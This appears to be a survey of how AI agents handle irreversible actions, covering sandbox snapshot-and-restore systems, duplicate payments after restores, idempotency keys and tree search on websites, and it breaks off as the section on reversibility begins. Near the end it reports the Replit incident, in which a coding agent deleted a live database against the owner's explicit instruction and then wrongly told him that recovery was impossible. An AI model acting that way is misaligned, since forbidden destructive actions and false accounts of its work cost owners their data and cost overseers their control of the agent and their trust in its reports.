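An action may have several possible results, and a single prediction can leave out the worst. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing ice, but half the time falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a safe detour takes 20.

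A world model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible results. If an agent might either cross safely or fall through, the model predicts a state between the two that never occurs, so the planner doesn't account for the risk of falling. Judging results by their distance to the goal makes the problem worse, because an agent that has fallen through near the goal counts as closer than one taking the detour.

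The planner CoLaP samples eight futures for each plan and averages the estimated time to the goal. It learns to estimate this time from recorded episodes. Because agents in the recordings fall through the ice but never climb out, the planner learns that falling takes one step and returning is practically impossible. On four simulated tasks with permanent hazards, CoLaP had a success rate of 91.4%. The rate fell to 70.1% when it predicted only one future, and to 63.4% when it used distance instead of time.

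CoLaP did poorly when the safe route was too long to plan. In a task where the agent had to push a block around a pit, CoLaP succeeded 13.5% of the time. The ordinary planner, which pushed the block straight across, succeeded 37.5% of the time.

A language model usually describes one likely result instead of an average, but either kind of prediction can obscure a rare loss. Suppose a customer has two orders and the agent is 95% sure which one arrived broken. If WebDreamer's predictions reflected this uncertainty exactly, an immediate refund would score 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Opening the order to check would count as "on track" and score 0.5, so the agent would issue the refund. If a refund for the wrong order counted as −20 instead of 0, the immediate refund would score −0.05 and the agent would check first.

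A large penalty helps only if at least one prediction includes the loss. Eight independent samples would all miss a 5% risk about 66% of the time. Losses were easier to catch in CoLaP's tests, because a typical crossing of a hazard failed half the time.

CoLaP also penalizes a permanent loss by no more than the length of the episode. If the ice broke only 10% of the time, crossing would take 14 steps on average and CoLaP would prefer it to the detour. This is reasonable in a simulation that restarts, but a customer's deleted records stay missing after the agent's task ends.

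The agent can sometimes avoid the gamble by gathering information first. In another of Chowdhury and colleagues' examples, two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked at random. Trying the wrong door adds eight steps, so guessing takes 14 on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds only two, for a total of 12. A planner that fixes its whole route in advance gains nothing from checking the switch, because the route can't depend on what the agent learns. CoLaP can plan different next steps for each observation. With a perfect simulator, this raised the success rate on the locked-door task from 59% to 87%.

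Likewise, in the refund example, opening the order is valuable because it can change which refund the agent issues, but a score for the next page alone doesn't include that value. The agent has to check the order number before it issues the refund, since learning the right one afterwards doesn't bring the money back.

### Emulated tools and test copies

Developers can also use simulated results to find dangerous behavior before they deploy an agent. ToolEmu uses GPT-4 to emulate tools by writing a plausible response to each call the agent makes. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covers 311 tools and 144 test cases, and takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the user's instructions are harmless but omit important details, and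 that an adversarial version of the emulator creates situations where mistakes are likely.

Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found were realistic. That rate is accurate enough to suggest what developers should investigate, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the emulator wrongly treated as harmless. ToolEmu can also invent a customer and her orders, whereas a world model used during a live task has to predict what will happen to a real customer's order.

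A staging copy is a separate installation of an application for testing. It runs the real code, so an agent can observe how the application responds instead of predicting it. If a shop's software rejects refunds larger than the original payment, the copy will reject them too, while a world model might predict that such a refund succeeds.

The copy may still give the wrong answer if its data are out of date. For example, it might accept a refund that another employee has already issued on the live site. It also usually replaces outside parties with stand-ins, so a simulated bank may approve every payment, and no customer reads the test emails. The copy can show that a refund request has the right format and changes the right record, but not that the real bank will pay it exactly once.

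Nguyen and colleagues avoided outdated data by saving the virtual machine's current state before trying each candidate. To do the same with a staging copy, a developer would have to copy the live system's state before each risky action, quickly enough that the system didn't change in the meantime.

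## Saving and restoring an agent's sandbox, and what a restore leaves undone: DeltaBox and ACRFence

If software can save an agent's environment, run a command and return to the saved state when the result is bad, nobody has to predict what the command will do. Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine isolated from the rest of the computer. Recent systems can save and restore a sandbox partway through a run in milliseconds, which makes backtracking practical for many coding tasks. But they restore only the sandbox, so they don't reverse a payment the agent has already sent.

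### Files and running processes

A coding agent changes files when it edits code or installs a package. It also leaves programs running, such as a test server or an interactive Python session, and these keep data in memory. Suppose the agent edits a function, loads it into a Python session and finds that the tests fail. Resetting the file with Git restores the old code on disk, but the session still has the new function in memory, so the next test runs code that is no longer in any file. Restoring only the session puts the old function back in memory but leaves the new one in the file.

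Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset files with Git and so lose the state of running programs. One way to recover that state is to copy back the original directory, restart everything and replay every earlier action. Another is to restore a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, including its memory.

The table compares these methods with DeltaBox, the team's own sandbox. The Git times are a typical range, and the other times are averages from searches for solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems.

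| Method | How it recovers running programs | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | It doesn't | 100–1,000 ms | 100–1,000 ms |
| Directory copy and replay | Runs every earlier action again | 313 ms, once per search | 14,221 ms |
| File copies and CRIU | Reloads saved processes | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Firecracker snapshots | Reloads the virtual machine | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Reloads the virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
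| E2B | Reloads the virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Copies a frozen process | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Replay takes 14 seconds, of which 51% goes to repeating earlier actions, 45% to restarting the agent and reloading its data, and only 4% to copying files. Virtual-machine snapshots avoid the repetition but spend time on parts of the machine that the agent never touched. After E2B restores a machine, most of the delay comes from waiting for the agent inside it to respond.

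### Layered files and frozen processes

Dong and colleagues found that a typical step changes about 0.005% of the files and 12% of the process memory. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes.

DeltaBox keeps files in a stack of layers, and only the top layer is writable. When a program opens a file, it gets the version nearest the top. To save the files, DeltaBox makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty one above it. If the agent then edits a file, DeltaBox copies the affected blocks into the new layer and leaves the older version unchanged, a method called copy-on-write. To restore the files, DeltaBox brings back the list of layers recorded at the save and puts an empty layer on top. This takes about 0.2 ms, however far back the save is.

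Linux already had a layered filesystem, but it fixes its stack of layers at the start, and the stack can't change while programs have files open. DeltaBox can change the stack while programs are running. When a program next uses a file it had already opened, DeltaBox redirects it to the right version.

DeltaBox saves processes with fork, an operating-system call that copies a running process. The copy and the original share memory until one of them writes to it, so the system doesn't have to duplicate everything at once. After the agent finishes an action, DeltaBox forks the process and freezes the copy. To return to that point, it stops the current process and forks the frozen one, which remains available for later restores.

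DeltaBox also writes each process to disk in the background with CRIU. If it has discarded the frozen process to free memory, it restores from the disk copy, which takes about 9 ms. It also uses the disk copy when an agent has other programs or threads running, because the fast method works only for a single-threaded process. An agent with a test server in the background would therefore need the slower disk restore.

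The files and the process have to match when the agent resumes. DeltaBox can switch the files and fork the process at the same time, but it doesn't send the restored process any commands until both finish. Otherwise, the process might read a file from the abandoned attempt. A save also becomes available only when both the files and the process have been saved, so a crash partway through cannot leave files without their matching process.

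### How much time faster restores save

DeltaBox saves the sandbox while the language model generates the next action, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the 10.83 ms save. Dong and colleagues replayed 12 recorded tree searches on three sandboxes. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the run time on E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% on DeltaBox.

These percentages depend on the speed of the model. An average search had about 26 saves and 28 restores, which would take roughly 40 seconds on E2B. If that was about 40% of the run time, the model and tools must have taken about a minute. If they had taken ten minutes, E2B's share would have been about 6%.

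The replays also followed decisions the agent had already made, so they measured the overhead of searching, not whether searching solved more problems. Nguyen and colleagues' judge gained little from seeing the real results of candidate actions, which is some reason for caution.

Fast copying is also useful for training. DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies of a process from one saved state, at 0.55 to 5.1 ms each. Zou and colleagues ran several alternative commands from the same point to label SWE-Verifier's training data, and a sandbox like DeltaBox would make that faster.

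The frozen processes use memory, however. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 saves. One remedy is to skip the save after a read-only action and repeat the action if the agent returns to that point. About 77% of the saves followed such actions.

### Planarian and other workloads

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system and tests it on system administration, software configuration, databases and games. The system also saves files and processes together and records only what has changed. It lengthened system administration tasks by 1% and configuration tasks by less than 3%, compared with 20% and 59% for a version that saved everything each time.

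Saving everything took ten times as long as a Planarian save, but it made a whole tree search only 9% slower. The agent made two model calls at each point in the search, and most of the saving happened during those calls. As with DeltaBox, faster saves help most when the model is fast or the agent saves very often.

In the games, the model could choose a saved point to return to after its character died. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent that could not return, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and in a simplified Minecraft. Some of this gain came from saving itself, which affects the game's timing. When Planarian saved the game but the agent could not go back, the agent still beat the ordinary one.

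Planarian can also restore a remote database. It sends the agent's requests through a program that records the rows each request changes, so it can later write the old values back, which is a form of compensating action. Keeping the database and sandbox consistent this way added 3% to completion time on 50 database tasks.

The method assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. Otherwise, writing back an old value could erase a colleague's update. Planarian refuses any remote request that it cannot reverse. This rule would stop the agent from sending email, which is safe but would rule out many useful tasks.

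### An agent that chooses where to return

A restore is useful only if it returns to a good point. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses that point. It can ask for a list of earlier points, each with a summary of what happened afterward. It then selects one and writes a note about what it has learned. The software restores the files and the agent's history to that point and adds the note to the history.

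In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy library, catalogue a set of images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six files. An agent that continued from there could not recreate them exactly and met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and met eight requirements after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and met all ten.

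The task comes from MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering assignments that the team built. After each failed submission, the agent receives a description of the first requirement it has not met. A run ends when the agent succeeds, or when it fails the same requirement five times in a row.

| What the agent does after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
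| Starts over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continues, with a safety check before every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Chooses a restore point with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The safety check blocked any action that a small model classified as dangerous. This nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, so preventing mistakes was much less effective here than recovering from them. But the check tested only for danger, whereas Web-Shepherd or SWE-Verifier would assess whether an action advanced the task.

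MettleBench is also a favorable test for AgentRewind because its assignments rely on ordinary operations that destroy data, such as dropping a database column, and its feedback indicates when the agent is stuck. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, or four more of the 89 tasks.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested AgentRewind with parts removed. When it restored the agent's history but not the files, GPT-5.4's success rate was 43.9%, below the 62.2% it reached without rewinding. The agent remembered an earlier state of the workspace, so it was mistaken about what the files contained. When AgentRewind restored everything but left out the note, the success rate was 51.2%, since the agent could repeat its mistake.

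AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and it skips some of them, including Git's own records and files with passwords. DeltaBox also restores processes, but it doesn't restore files outside the task's repository. Neither can undo a request to an outside service. An agent that returns to a point before such a request is in the same position as GPT-5.4 was when its history was restored but its files were not.

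### The payment that happens twice

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, use a payment to illustrate this problem. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and sends the request, and the bank transfers the money. A later step crashes, and the software restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it writes the request again with a new reference number. The bank checks for repeated reference numbers, finds none and transfers another $500.

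ACRFence tested this using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The bank paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

Ten runs with one model are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but they show that a restore can reliably cause a second payment. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new reference number from that of the restore, because an agent that was never restored had no reason to pay again. A third set of runs, with software supplying the original number after a restore, would have shown whether the bank's check was enough to prevent the second payment.

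Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated or leftover tool effects from the user communities and documentation of 12 frameworks for building agents. They found at least 45 reports, with at least one for every framework. CrewAI users described agents resending emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The number of reports partly reflects how many people use each framework, and some cases had causes other than a restore.

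Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks without a language model. CrewAI repeated completed work after a restore, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph did not repeat work when a run paused for human input, but it repeated recorded work after a crash. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeated some work, but its documentation warns developers to make that work safe to repeat.

Human approval didn't always prevent duplicates either. When several processes resumed the same run after one approval, the approved action usually ran once for each process. Khan fixed this by requiring each process to claim the approval in a shared database before acting, so only one could proceed.

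### Outputs that nobody can recall

Zheng and colleagues trace the underlying problem to research on recovery in distributed systems, including work by Strom and Yemini in 1985. A group of computers can agree to return to an earlier state and discard the messages they have sent each other since. But they cannot take back a message to someone outside the group, such as an instruction to a bank or a printed receipt. Researchers call this the output commit problem. Before a system sends an output, it must make sure it will never need to return to a state from before the output was sent.

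A system can do this by holding its outputs until it no longer needs the earlier state. For example, an agent could keep its emails in an outbox until the task is complete. This doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue, such as a confirmation from the bank.

The other approach is to record enough information to repeat the computation exactly after a crash. An ordinary program that starts from the same state with the same recorded inputs will produce the same payment request, so the bank can recognize it as a repeat. A language model may produce a different request, even when developers set it to choose the most likely word every time, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. An agent that makes up a random reference number will almost certainly make up a different one after the restart.

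### Keys for recognizing a repeated request

A duplicate-detection key, usually called an idempotency key, is a label that identifies one intended action. The first time a service receives a key, it carries out the request and stores the response. If it receives the same key again, it returns the stored response without repeating the action. The reference number in the bank example would have worked this way if the agent had reused it.

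*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much these keys help when a request times out or gets lost. The tests covered 25,930 runs with nine models and simulated services for billing, email and other work. When a request succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models caused a duplicate only 0.5% of the time because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs.

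Li proves that checking cannot solve this second case unless the agent knows how long a request might take. The agent has to resend a lost payment but not a delayed one, and the two look the same until the delayed one arrives. If the original request and the resent one have the same key, the bank carries out whichever arrives first and ignores the other.

Waiting longer before checking is less effective than having every service accept keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still allowed duplicates in 16% of runs. Without that wait, duplicates occurred in 8% of runs when every service accepted keys.

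Making every service accept keys lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% across four models and a range of faults. Agents that reused the original key after a delayed request caused no duplicates in 432 retries. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

Li's agents almost always reused a key because they could still read it in their history. A restore removes the key from the history, which is why ACRFence's bank received a new number each time. The software that runs the agent therefore has to store the key where a restore doesn't affect it. Li suggests that this software assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry.

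What the key depends on also matters. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, software computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the approximate time. This works for an exact repeat soon afterwards. If a restored agent words the payment note differently or tries again much later, the key changes and the bank pays twice. A key tied to "the refund for order 1042" would stay the same in both cases.

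### Logs of completed actions

Keys work only with services that accept them. For other services, the software can keep an effect log, a record of each outside action and the response to it. After a restore, it compares the agent's new request with the log. If the log already contains the action, the software gives the agent the recorded response without sending the request to the service.

It is hard to tell whether two requests are for the same action. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) requires an exact match. If a rewritten program changes the contents or order of its earlier requests, the system stops replaying responses and goes back to making calls one at a time. Under this rule, a payment with a new reference number would not match the original.

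Zheng and colleagues propose that a language model make the comparison instead. It would ignore details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and recipient. If the requests matched, the agent would get the recorded response. Otherwise, the software would block the call, show the agent the earlier entry, and let it proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch.

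The team did not build or test this remedy. The ten duplicated payments show that the problem exists, but not that ACRFence would solve it. The comparison could also be wrong. If a user owes Bob two payments of $500, the model might treat the second as a repeat and return the first receipt, leaving the second unpaid.

A log can also be incomplete, because the computer may crash after the bank has paid but before the software records the response. *Nexus* (2026) tested a crash at this point in six runs. Without a log, there were 18 duplicate actions. With a log, the software recognized the uncertain action and paused, but six duplicates still occurred when the experimenters told it to try again. Only the outside service could have prevented those six, by recognizing the repeated request.

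The software should therefore log each request before sending it, and complete the log entry when the response arrives. After a crash or restore, the software uses the entry to decide what to do.

| What the log contains | What may have happened | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | The request was never sent | Send it |
| An entry with a response | The action is complete | Return the recorded response |
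| An entry without a response | The action may or may not have happened | Ask the service, or send the request again with the same key |

If the service can't report what happened and doesn't accept keys, the software has to stop and ask a person.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system that combines a log, keys and a check with the service. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it caused no repeated actions, while each of three simpler systems caused 117. When Xu turned off the check, the keys still prevented duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the system could not determine whether the action had happened. An agent in that position might tell a customer that a refund had failed when the money had already been sent.

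The full system handled about a seventh as many actions as the simplest system in the same time. Xu used recorded model responses, so this figure excludes the time a model takes to propose each action, and the slowdown would be smaller in a real run. A developer could also log only the actions that change state.

A log also helps the software choose a restore point. Before restoring a sandbox, the software can check the log for outside actions taken since the save. If there are none, the agent can return safely. If there is a payment, the software can choose a later save or tell the agent what it has already done. Most restores should be safe. At Anthropic's estimated rate of irreversible calls, about 85% of 20-call stretches would contain none if such calls were spread evenly.

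## Tree search on websites where some clicks are permanent: WebOperator

A developer can snapshot a container but not someone else's website, so a web agent can return to an earlier page only through the browser. The site keeps any changes the agent has made since. This is a problem for tree search, which explores several routes through a site and has to go back each time it switches routes. WebOperator, a system from December 2025, adapts tree search to sites where some clicks are permanent.

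### Best-first search with reset and replay

Koh and colleagues treat each state of the browser as a node in a tree and each action as a branch. Their program keeps a queue of states and repeatedly visits the one with the highest score. To score a state, the program averages 20 ratings of the recent screenshots from a multimodal model, which uses the same scale that WebDreamer later used for predicted pages. The agent then samples five actions from that state, and the program adds the resulting states to the queue. After visiting up to 20 states, the agent goes to the best one it has found.

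GPT-4o completed more tasks when it could search more. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, it completed 24.5% without search, 32.0% when it could visit five states and 37.0% when it could visit 20. With perfect scoring in place of the model's judgement, it completed 43.5%.

To switch branches, the program resets the site and replays the actions that lead to the chosen state. Suppose an agent has opened a customer's order history, filtered it to March and clicked on an order. To return to the filtered list, it starts at the homepage, opens the history and sets the filter again.

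Replaying a route assumes that the same actions always lead to the same page. On a live shop, items sell out and lists change order, so the third link may now open a different product. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pages, data and layouts of live sites drift between runs. The agent also can't reset a live site's database. If it posted a comment on a branch it later abandoned, the comment stays, and replaying a route that includes the comment posts it twice.

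The problem may also affect test sites. According to Kerboua and colleagues, an agent's changes in WebArena and VisualWebArena persist from one task to the next. If starting a new task doesn't restore the database, switching branches probably doesn't either, so some of the searches may have continued on sites that their abandoned branches had altered.

### What an action changes

*WebOperator* divides a website's state into temporary and persistent parts. The temporary part includes the scroll position, the open tabs and the text in an unfinished form. The persistent part includes data on the server, cookies and other data that the site stores in the browser. The search treats an action differently depending on which part it changes.

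| Kind of action | What it does | Example | How the search treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Changes only temporary state | Scroll, open a menu, follow a link | Executes it early |
| Destructive | Changes persistent state | Submit a form, delete an item, log out | Postpones it |
| Terminating | Ends the task with an answer | Stop and report a price | Usually waits until the agent has proposed stopping several times |
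| Invalid | Would cause an error | Click a disabled button | Rejects it and requests another |

The "destructive" category includes both changing a GitLab status, which the agent could change back, and paying for an order. The search treats them the same way.

At each step, GPT-4o proposes up to three actions from three different prompts. One contains only the recent history, another adds examples from similar past runs, and the third rewords the task more clearly. GPT-4o then scores each action with Web-Shepherd's checklist method before any of them is carried out on the site. WebOperator can therefore give a mistaken order a low score and never place it, whereas Koh and colleagues' program scores the page that an action leads to, so it would have to place the order before judging it.

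When two prompts produce the same action, WebOperator adds the scores of the two proposals. Two proposals to click the same link, each with a score of 0.4, become one action with a score of 0.8, which ranks above a different action with 0.5. This favors actions that more than one prompt produces, which helps unless those prompts lead to the same misreading of the task.

### A queue that postpones risky clicks

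WebOperator keeps proposed actions from every page in a single queue that holds up to four. It normally executes safe actions first and destructive ones when no safe action is left. This lets the agent explore before it changes anything.

However, the postponement can be short. In the published pseudocode, the program takes the highest-scoring action, even if it is destructive, when more than four actions are waiting or more than one of them is destructive. Each step can add three actions and removes only one, so the queue can exceed four by the second step, and a high-scoring click on "Place order" might wait only one step.

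When the program trims the queue, it keeps only the best destructive action, because executing one would make the others obsolete. After a certain number of destructive actions, it prefers ending the task to making another change. It doesn't ask anyone to approve a destructive action. The paper mentions human help only for captchas, the puzzles sites use to keep out automated visitors.

### Returning through a parallel tab

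If the best action in the queue belongs to an earlier page, the agent has to return to that page. WebOperator shortens the return with checkpoints, which are pages that look the same after a refresh and have a different address from the page before them. The agent opens the nearest checkpoint by its address and replays only the remaining steps, such as scrolling or typing into a form. In the order-history example, the filtered list might have its own address, so the agent could open it directly.

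WebOperator backtracks in a parallel tab while the original page stays open. During the replay, it compares the new tab with the observations it stored on the first visit. It looks for the element the agent used next, such as a button, and checks that its label, value and other properties are the same. It also compares the surrounding part of the accessibility tree. If everything matches, the agent continues in the new tab; otherwise, WebOperator closes that tab and picks another action from the queue.

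Comparing only the neighborhood of one element lets the agent return to a page where an advertisement has changed, but it could miss a relevant change elsewhere on the page, such as a new total in the shopping cart. *SynWeaver* (2026), which also returns to earlier pages, compares whole pages. It checks the address first, then the accessibility tree, and can compare images if the trees differ too much. It removes all digits before comparing the trees, so a changed price or order number wouldn't count as a difference. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) describes a simpler rollback to the earlier page's address, which by itself would not restore text typed into a form.

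The parallel tab protects the page that the agent has open, but not the customer's account, because both tabs belong to the same browser and connect to the same server. If WebOperator has misclassified "Add to cart" as a safe action, replaying it in the new tab puts a second item in the customer's cart, and closing the tab doesn't remove it.

The paper's text and pseudocode also differ on when the comparison happens. The text puts it before each replayed action, while the pseudocode puts it after. An agent following the pseudocode could therefore click on a page that had already changed and discover the mismatch only afterwards.

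### Making the current page the new root

Once WebOperator has confirmed that an action was destructive, it marks all earlier pages as invalid so that the search won't return to them. It empties the queue and continues the search from the current page, which becomes the root of a new tree.

Suppose the agent has just issued a refund. Its stored observation of the order page may still show a "Refund" button. Discarding that observation keeps the agent from planning around outdated information. It also prevents a later replay from starting before the refund and issuing it again, which is the mistake that ACRFence demonstrated with bank transfers.

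The rule also discards useful options. If the agent changes the display currency on a travel site, it loses every page it has explored, even though most are still valid. If the refund was for the wrong order, the new tree starts from a state that already contains the mistake. The paper lists such dead ends among the reasons that WebOperator fails tasks.

### Guessing from the button and checking the request

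WebOperator must recognize destructive actions before they happen so it can postpone them. Its first test is based only on the type of action and the element involved. A click on a button counts as potentially destructive unless the button opens a pop-up or its label suggests something harmless, such as "Back", "Search" or "Refresh". Pressing Enter after filling in a field also counts as potentially destructive. Links and all other elements count as safe, as does any action taken while signed out.

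After the action, WebOperator runs a second test on the requests that the browser sent to the server. In HTTP, a GET request retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually send or change it. If the action triggered one of those four, WebOperator treats it as destructive and starts a new tree.

The request test confirmed only about 37% of the actions the first test flagged, but an unconfirmed warning only delays a harmless click. The paper doesn't report how many destructive actions the first test missed, which matters more on a site where clicks are permanent.

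The 37% also depends on how reliable the request test is. Many sites use POST for things that change nothing the user cares about, such as complicated searches or recording clicks for advertisers. On a site that records every click this way, every action would look destructive, and the agent could never go back. The test can also mistake a rejected request for a destructive one. In one of the team's examples, an agent entered a web address on a forum's submission page and got a server error when it submitted the post. If the request was a POST, as form submissions usually are, the test would count it as destructive even if nothing had been saved.

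The test can also miss real changes. Some sites log users out or cancel a subscription through an ordinary link that sends a GET request. Such a click would pass both tests, although the paper gives logging out as an example of a destructive action. A page can also change cookies or stored browser data without sending any request. Some email services hold a message for a few seconds so the user can cancel it, so the request that sends it may go out after the program has stopped monitoring requests.

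Purchases without an account are another gap. The first test never flags a user who isn't signed in, so a guest's click on "Pay now" would count as safe until the payment request had gone out.

### Results with GPT-4o

WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. With the same model, Koh and colleagues' search completed 19.2%, and *Branch-and-Browse*, another tree search that replays earlier pages, completed 35.8%.

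The agents had different limits, so these differences don't measure the value of safer backtracking. Koh and colleagues' agent stopped after five actions. WebOperator had up to 20 steps, and its code doesn't count backtracking toward that limit. With a five-step limit, WebOperator's success rate was 24.4%, much closer to the older system's.

The ablation is more informative. The team started with a simple agent and added one part of the system at a time, testing each version on 155 WebArena tasks.

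| Version, each including the parts above it | Tasks completed | Success rate | Actions proposed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposed action at a time | 74 | 47.74% | 9.30 |
| Offers only actions possible on the page | 76 | 49.03% | 9.17 |
| Rejects invalid actions | 83 | 53.55% | 8.67 |
| Proposes several actions | 82 | 52.90% | 24.06 |
| Merges duplicates | 84 | 54.19% | 25.39 |
| Varies the prompts | 85 | 54.84% | 25.30 |
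| Plain tree search | 80 | 51.61% | 24.79 |
| New root after a destructive action, and checkpoints | 80 | 51.61% | 27.09 |
| Queue that considers the type of action | 91 | 58.71% | 29.67 |
| Parallel tab with comparison | 93 | 60.00% | 31.34 |

Eleven of the 19 additional tasks were gained before the agent could backtrack. Rejecting invalid actions added seven of those 11 and slightly reduced the number of proposals. Plain tree search then lost five tasks, but the rest of the system gained 13, for a net gain of eight.

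The queue accounts for most of the recovery, with 11 more tasks. But it postpones both terminating and destructive actions, and the ablation doesn't separate the two effects. Some of the improvement may have come from agents no longer stopping too early, which is unrelated to permanent changes.

Adding checkpoints and starting a new tree after a destructive action, tested together, did not change the total number of tasks completed, but results on individual sites did change. The agent completed four more tasks on the forum and four fewer on the map. The map is read-only, so the loss there must have come from the checkpoints or from chance. Starting a new tree may still matter to the full system, because the queue was tested only with that feature in place.

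With 155 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 55% is about four points, or six tasks. The loss from plain tree search and the net gain of eight tasks are both small enough to be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the improvement from 74 to 93 tasks.

About 40% of the tasks that WebOperator completed on the full benchmark involved at least one return to an earlier page, and fewer than 3% involved five or more. The team takes this as evidence that backtracking is important, but an agent that goes back and then succeeds might also have succeeded by going forward. If backtracking had been essential in 40% of the successes, the version without it should have completed far fewer than 85 of the 155 tasks.

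As in the Web-Shepherd experiments, unwanted changes made during a task would not normally have counted against the agent. WebOperator's safety features could therefore be more valuable than the success rates indicate, or they could miss many permanent changes without lowering those rates.

WebOperator also completed 82 of 129 tasks on live websites, compared with 63 for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. This shows that WebOperator can work on pages that nobody can reset. But nearly two-thirds of the tasks were on Wolfram Alpha, Hugging Face, Google Search and a preprint archive, where people mostly look things up, and only three were on Amazon or Booking. The two agents also differ in ways other than search, so the comparison doesn't show how much backtracking contributed.

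### WebArena since GPT-4o

The team tested WebOperator with GPT-4o, which was already an old model, and newer agents have since scored higher. In late November 2026, WebOperator ranked 13th in Steel.dev's list of WebArena results. WebTactix, another tree search, ranked first with 74.3%, using the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. That score leaves out 13 tasks and would be 73.2% if they counted as failures. The ranking omits at least one higher result, a 75.7% from May 2026 that Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks* lists for an agent called cotomi Act. Koh and colleagues give the human success rate as 78%.

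Small models have also caught up. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a 73.6% success rate for a 27-billion-parameter model. On WebArena-Verified, an audited version of the benchmark, the 35-billion-parameter model in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) did better than the trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max.

Kerboua and colleagues' newer benchmark is harder and better suited to studying permanent changes. It has 300 tasks on 20 web applications and restores each application before every task, so one task's mistakes can't affect the next. The best agents, based on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of the tasks.

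It is unclear how much tree search adds for models like these, although WebTactix's score shows that it can still be part of a leading system. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) cautions that WebArena scores above 70% come from strong models combined with specialized software, including search and memory. Measuring the contribution of search would require repeating WebOperator's ablation with a current model.

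## Judging whether a tool call can be undone: POLAR and Reversibility Classes

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database and then gave its owner false information about whether he could recover it. The owner, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. He was building an app with an agent from Replit, which sells tools for writing and hosting software, and had told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 executive records and about as many company records.

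The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, making a rollback impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his July 19 post that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. Both reports rely on Lemkin's account, but it fits what Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, has said. According to NDTV, he called the deletion unacceptable and said that users could restore backups with one click.

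SaaStr attributes the false claim partly to the agent lacking access to Replit's backup documentation. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The opposite mistake is more dangerous before an action, because an agent that wrongly assumes a backup exists may delete the only copy.

A correct answer can also go out of date. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit documentation that described rollbacks as including database changes. According to Replit's current *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it, and restoring a production database (the one the live app uses) is a separate procedure. In response to the incident, Replit separated development databases from production ones, which protects live data even if the agent is wrong about backups.

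### Three conditions for exact restoration

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write that state back without help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change.

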